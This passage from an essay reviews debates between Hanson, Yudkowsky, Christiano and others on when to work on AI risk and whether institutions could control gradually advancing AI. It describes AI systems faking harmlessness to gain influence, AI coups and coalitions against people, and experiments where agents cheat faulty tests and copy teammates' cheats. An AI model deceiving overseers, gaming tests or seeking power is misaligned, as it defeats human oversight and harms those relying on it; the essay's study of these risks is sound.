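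Shapira also questioned the use of historical trends, arguing that anyone asked whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would work out the effects of the explosion, not consult the average length of past economic eras. Hanson responded in the comments that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would change, only uncertainty and several unlikely assumptions. Shapira answered that some fairly simple design could probably plan its way to almost any goal, and asked why the path to the first such design should be long. This argument gives no date, and Shapira did expect something like foom. But a deadline of a decade or two would undermine the comparison with 1500 even for someone who rejected the rest of Shapira's views.

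### Knowing when the time has come

A plan to wait needs a way to decide when to stop. Two months after Hanson's post, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no agreed signal would appear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people can argue about it.

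Yudkowsky thought the signs of AGI would be open to dispute in the same way, and that experts would often miss them. In 1901, two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright said it was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they are famous surprises, and he admitted that many people who predicted a long wait had been right. But he argued that a researcher who doesn't yet know how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

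This is a problem for Hanson's tracking system, which would rely partly on experts' judgements of how close they were to solving particular problems. Events since then have partly supported Hanson, because progress has been regular enough for METR to chart, so a tracker would have something to measure. But people who look at the same charts still make forecasts that differ by a decade or more, much as Yudkowsky expected. A tracking system would therefore need a threshold that people had agreed on beforehand, and Hanson didn't propose one.

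Yudkowsky also distrusted plans to act later. In his institute's early years, people who planned to donate the next year were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could and then publish it.

### Attempts to work out a schedule

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord considered which kinds of work should come first, and accepted much of what Hanson later argued. People see distant threats poorly, so specific research done early may address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

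But Ord reached nearly the opposite conclusion about building a field. An hour spent early on recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later, and it is more useful to find out early that a movement is heading in the wrong direction. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, which by his schedule ended in 2024, followed by more research on specific risks. He based this on surveys in which AI experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. Hanson thought field-building premature because he expected a much longer wait. If they had expected the same wait, the two might have given fairly similar advice.

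Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the problem into a calculation. They imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Spending more in a single year brings diminishing returns. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. Leaving aside a discount for other catastrophes, the funder tries to maximise

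*∫ p(t) s(t) dt*

where *p(t)* is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*, and *s(t)* is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then.

Using their best guesses for the inputs, Cook and Corlouer found that funders should spend between about 5% and 35% of their capital each year until 2030. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3%. The recommended rate was highest when they assumed that AGI would probably arrive by about 2030 and that making it safe was hard. With the same difficulty but a median arrival date of 2050, the rate fell to about 5 or 6%. In that case the exact timing hardly mattered, because the best schedule was less than 2% better than spending a steady 4% a year.

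Cook and Corlouer also modelled the warning Hanson hoped for. If funders got a year's notice and could spend 20% of their money during it, the result was 56% better than with no notice. Even with this notice, the best strategy in the model was to spend faster beforehand rather than save for the final year. Early spending also rose when research was highly serial, so that each advance made the next more expensive, a result they had not fully explained.

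The model supports Dai less than the absence of foom from its inputs suggests, because it treats the arrival of AGI as a deadline, and preparedness on that date determines whether things go well. Hanson expected people to keep correcting mistakes after advanced AI arrived, and thought that only something like foom would prevent this. The latest median arrival date in the main results was also 2050, far earlier than Hanson expected. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* noticed that spending peaked after the single most likely arrival date, and wondered whether this was a reason to reject the model. This can happen when the funder's money grows faster than the chance of arrival falls, but it makes the recommended spending rates harder to trust.

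Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a more modest case for starting some slow work early. For example, developing a strong AI safety community in China will probably take a long time, and it looks more valuable if AGI is further off. So people who expect a long wait would lose something by putting off all such work. Research aimed at AGI arriving soon can also train people who go on to other problems if it takes longer.

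### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson advised waiting until there were real systems to study, and by 2026 there were some. Suppose a developer tests a new model before release, finds that it deceives its testers and acts outside its authorised tasks, and holds back the release.

Hanson could fairly claim some support from such a case, because the fault would have shown up in an actual model before release, and nobody in 2017 could have examined that model. But the developer could hold back the release only if it already had tests and a standard for judging the results. If researchers began to think about how to detect deception only after seeing the model, the tests would come too late for it. One cancelled release also couldn't show how often such tests miss a fault.

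In 2023 Hanson had another reason to discount evidence from existing models. He wrote that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would be broadly capable agents with hidden intentions. A model that deceived its testers and strayed outside its authorised tasks would be noticeably closer to those systems. It might still differ greatly from later systems, but researchers could do the kind of work on it that Hanson said was worth waiting for.

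## Whether ordinary institutions could control AI that advances gradually

After Hanson's post on foom, some readers complained to him privately that he had ignored people who worried about AI without expecting foom. He responded with *An Outside View of AI Control*, in which he imagined a mostly peaceful world where software does nearly all jobs and no project quickly gets far ahead of the others. He considered what losing control of AI would mean there and whom it would hurt.

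### Narrow tasks and local losses

Hanson expected most software to do narrow tasks. A narrow tool can do its job badly, or an enemy can take it over, but outside warfare it seldom causes harm by doing its job too well. AI risk researchers fear a system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively, but that failure requires a task with a wide scope. Hanson's examples were investment, management, law and governance, which largely consist of deciding what other people or systems should do. He thought organisations would know to take extra care with software that did this work.

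Hanson also thought the harm would fall mainly on those involved. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors in a firm run by AI may lose their money. Citizens who let an AI tell the police whom to jail may end up in jail themselves, or suffer more crime. He granted that "local" losses were getting larger as people coordinated on a wider scale, but saw this as only a modest reason for concern.

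The police example doesn't fit his argument very well. A dissatisfied customer can leave a dating service, but a prisoner can't opt out of police software, even if he voted against it. Law and government affect people who never chose the system, so losses become less local as software takes over more of that work.

As in 2008, Hanson expected AIs to rely on institutions such as property rights to control one another, and he hoped these would protect people too. He claimed only that the protection would be modest and short-run. He wrote that wars and revolutions might come faster in a faster economy, and that people who couldn't keep up would need allies who could, such as ems or friendly software. The first point is a large concession, because an economy that doubles every month instead of every fifteen years changes 180 times as fast. If upheavals sped up in proportion, a century's worth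 would fit into about seven months.

For people who wanted to do something now, Hanson suggested saving money or improving society's general institutions. His example was *futarchy*, his own proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and officials use betting markets to choose policies. Better institutions would help with whatever problems arose later. Hanson therefore saw a use for early effort, but he didn't think it should be specifically about AI.

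### Many services or a few large agents

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for keeping AI systems' tasks narrow. Drexler expected powerful AI to consist of many services, often from separate firms, each with a task so narrow that pursuing it would not lead the service to take over the world. Developing better services would be a separate service, so no system would need to improve itself.

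Hanson quoted three critics who thought large unified systems might do better. Peter McCluskey suggested that a cure for cancer might come hours or months later if people had to check every sub-task than if a unified agent did the work. McCluskey knew of no realistic case in which such a delay would give people a strong reason to use the agent, but found this one close enough to be unsettling. Rohin Shah argued that machine learning systems trained on a whole task tend to beat systems that engineers have divided into parts. The third critic thought many complex tasks don't separate neatly, and that modules simple enough for people to understand would be uncompetitive.

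These fears reminded Hanson of Marx's prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists who study the matter say that firms do best to make what they must coordinate closely and buy the rest, and most scholars don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson wrote that if size is the danger, governments should remove rules that favour large technology firms, such as regulations that small ones can't afford to follow.

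Large language models are closer to what the critics expected, since one model can do several jobs that Drexler listed as separate services. Users can still divide a job among several copies of a model, but copies with the same training may share the same faults.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

The best-known account of a catastrophe without foom is Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano thought AI probably would not take its creators by surprise and quickly overpower everyone, and he described two slower problems instead.

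Christiano expected one problem to come from goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't learn in the same way whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected easily measured goals to be pursued increasingly well compared with goals that are hard to measure. Companies would pursue profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would notice and correct such problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for humans to reason about. Many would be getting richer, and well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

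The other problem is that training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would score well in training because that is how it gains influence. If developers reward systems for seeming harmless, they also reward those that are good at pretending to be. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. He was somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right aims before they were clever enough to fake them.

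Influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful at first. Occasionally one would fail badly, for instance when an automated company ran off with its investors' money. If people dealt well with the small failures, they might never get a larger warning. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off failures in many automated systems at once, and people would depend on those systems too heavily to recover.

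In both accounts, AI weakens the courts, police and companies that Hanson relied on for control, even if no project gets far ahead. Christiano wrote that fast progress made both problems worse, though he was scared even if people had several years.

### The dispute over agency rents

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agents. In economics, an agent is someone paid to help another person, the *principal*. *Agency rents* are what an agent gains, beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot fully see what it knows and does. Hanson thought that rents and other losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If a principal loses a fifth of what agents produce, a tenfold rise in output multiplies both the loss and what the principal keeps by ten.

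Economists have found many conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information and easy coordination among agents. Hanson wrote that they had not found smarter agents harder to manage, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents those agents collect are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable people. He added that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify starting work on AI risk so early.

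But other things may not be equal. Thousands of copies of one AI model could well take hidden actions and coordinate easily, which are two of the conditions on Hanson's list.

In 2020 two researchers reviewed the economic literature and asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would make AIs richer as a group, and humans would then face a competitor for the first time. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Humans would still have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a conflict could leave them worse off in every way. Much of Hanson's evidence therefore doesn't bear on Christiano's argument, because economists who measure rents don't study what agents later do with the money. But Hanson's reading was understandable, because Christiano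 had written of companies turning to extortion and theft.

The reviewers also found that economists had rarely studied agents smarter than their principals. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without that assumption would be easy to write. In such a model, a principal might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way to reduce it would kill everybody. Garrett thought economists had paid little attention to such cases because the result was so obvious. The literature is therefore weak evidence that AI agents are safe, and it gives no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

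Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected to the example of the child monarch. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England while serving as his protector. In the Thai kingdom of Ayutthaya, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that agents in economic studies behave tolerably because strong institutions punish them when they go too far, and that AIs might escape such punishment. A reader answered that adult rulers have lost their thrones too, so the useful comparison would be how often child and adult rulers were deposed, but nobody in the exchange had the figures.

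The reviewers accepted that most of these models assume that contracts can be enforced. They thought this reasonable while AIs were about as clever as people, or if powerful AIs enforced the contracts. They also argued that if contracts with AIs became unenforceable, people would quickly notice and stop using them. That answer works for a single firm with an unreliable supplier, but less well in Christiano's scenario, where people may not notice in time and can't easily do without the machines.

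### Coups and coalitions

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* Hanson considered what would happen if an AI stopped obeying its owners. A taxi firm would soon notice if its scheduling software stopped sending cars to passengers, and could replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or army might do substantial damage before its owners could cut off its supplies. But people have long known that managers and generals can stage coups, and the usual precautions seemed adequate to Hanson. One firm's loss of control seldom threatens another, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders harmed by a car or plane. He did not see why an AI's coup should worry outsiders much more than a human one.

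Hanson also thought it implausible that AIs would all join together against people. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that Christiano and others expected smooth progress and still worried about AI coups. He noted that European powers divided up Africa even though they constantly fought one another, and that a Native American leader who relied on the rules that kept peace among Europeans would have made a disastrous mistake. He thought AIs might combine even more easily, especially if they were copies of one model with similar values.

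Hanson replied that he doubted this coalition in particular. He noted that AIs would begin as people's creations, each serving a particular person, whereas people had not begun as the creations and servants of horses. Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, whose people hire Europeans from 1500 onwards and refuse to learn any of their skills. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo's point was that the islanders would get little protection from the Europeans having started as their servants.

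The story assumes that the newcomers start with their own interests. AI systems might not, if their designers give them the right goals. Kokotajlo agreed that building the AIs would be a huge advantage in that case. Hanson's confidence in institutions therefore depends partly on how well alignment works, which is the problem he wanted to postpone.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the worry into an account that requires neither a coup nor coordination among AIs. They argued that economies and governments serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

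Pay for labour has made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. If AI replaces human workers, people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

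Kulveit and colleagues distinguished two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues answered Hanson more directly than Christiano did, because they explained why firms and nations have stayed largely under control and why that might change. Their argument also makes it harder to follow Hanson's advice to deal with problems as they appear, since people would have to notice the problems while they still had enough influence to correct them. They were closer to Hanson on where to work. They thought that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough and that society's institutions needed attention too, much as he had suggested in 2017.

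They could not test the full process and gave no date for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while companies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their influence.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers can study groups of AI agents, though they can't run an experiment on a whole society. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments involving about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Passing the test was an easily measured stand-in for working software, as in Christiano's first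 problem.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

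Warnings from honest agents did more to reduce cheating. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The system had not labelled the cheat as accepted in that experiment. In a similar experiment where it had, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid also placed a cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Without warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem.

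These results make it risky to assume that AIs will keep one another honest. They also show how one agent's fault can spread, which is necessary for the correlated failure Christiano describes. But the agents had no money, customers or reputation to lose, so Vaid's experiments were only a weak test of Hanson's kind of deterrence. Most of them used a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

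*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient, but meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

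With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the catch rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore couldn't predict a team's behaviour from the model's ability or from its performance on another task.

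Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents kept to their own parts of the job and were less likely to test the whole system or repair harm they discovered. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and able to change any part of it.

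Hanson could reasonably welcome this result, since making someone responsible is ordinary management. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative agents, all Claude models, and could arrange each team as they liked and measure the damage afterwards. No one has that much control over an economy, where firms choose their own structures and may profit from leaving a problem alone.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

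A lawsuit in September 2026 involved the kind of institutions Hanson relied on. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, and that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

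The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down by itself, but their complaint cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against doing that. If the subscribers are right about the law, rival companies cannot legally agree to slow down together, and a company that slows down alone risks losing business. Law and competition, which Hanson expected to restrain dangerous organisations, could in this case make it harder for companies to slow down voluntarily.

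Courts and regulators have good reason to distrust such agreements, because companies can use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the government's hostility to the companies' request for an exemption. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation, in which case companies may not need an exemption. Amodei had asked for only a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies need not wait for an exemption to begin.

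The suit shows only that people can challenge AI companies quickly. It contains one side's allegations, and even a ruling for the subscribers would not settle how fast AI can safely advance. The subscribers accepted that the companies could ask the government for regulation instead, but President Trump had rejected calls to regulate them.
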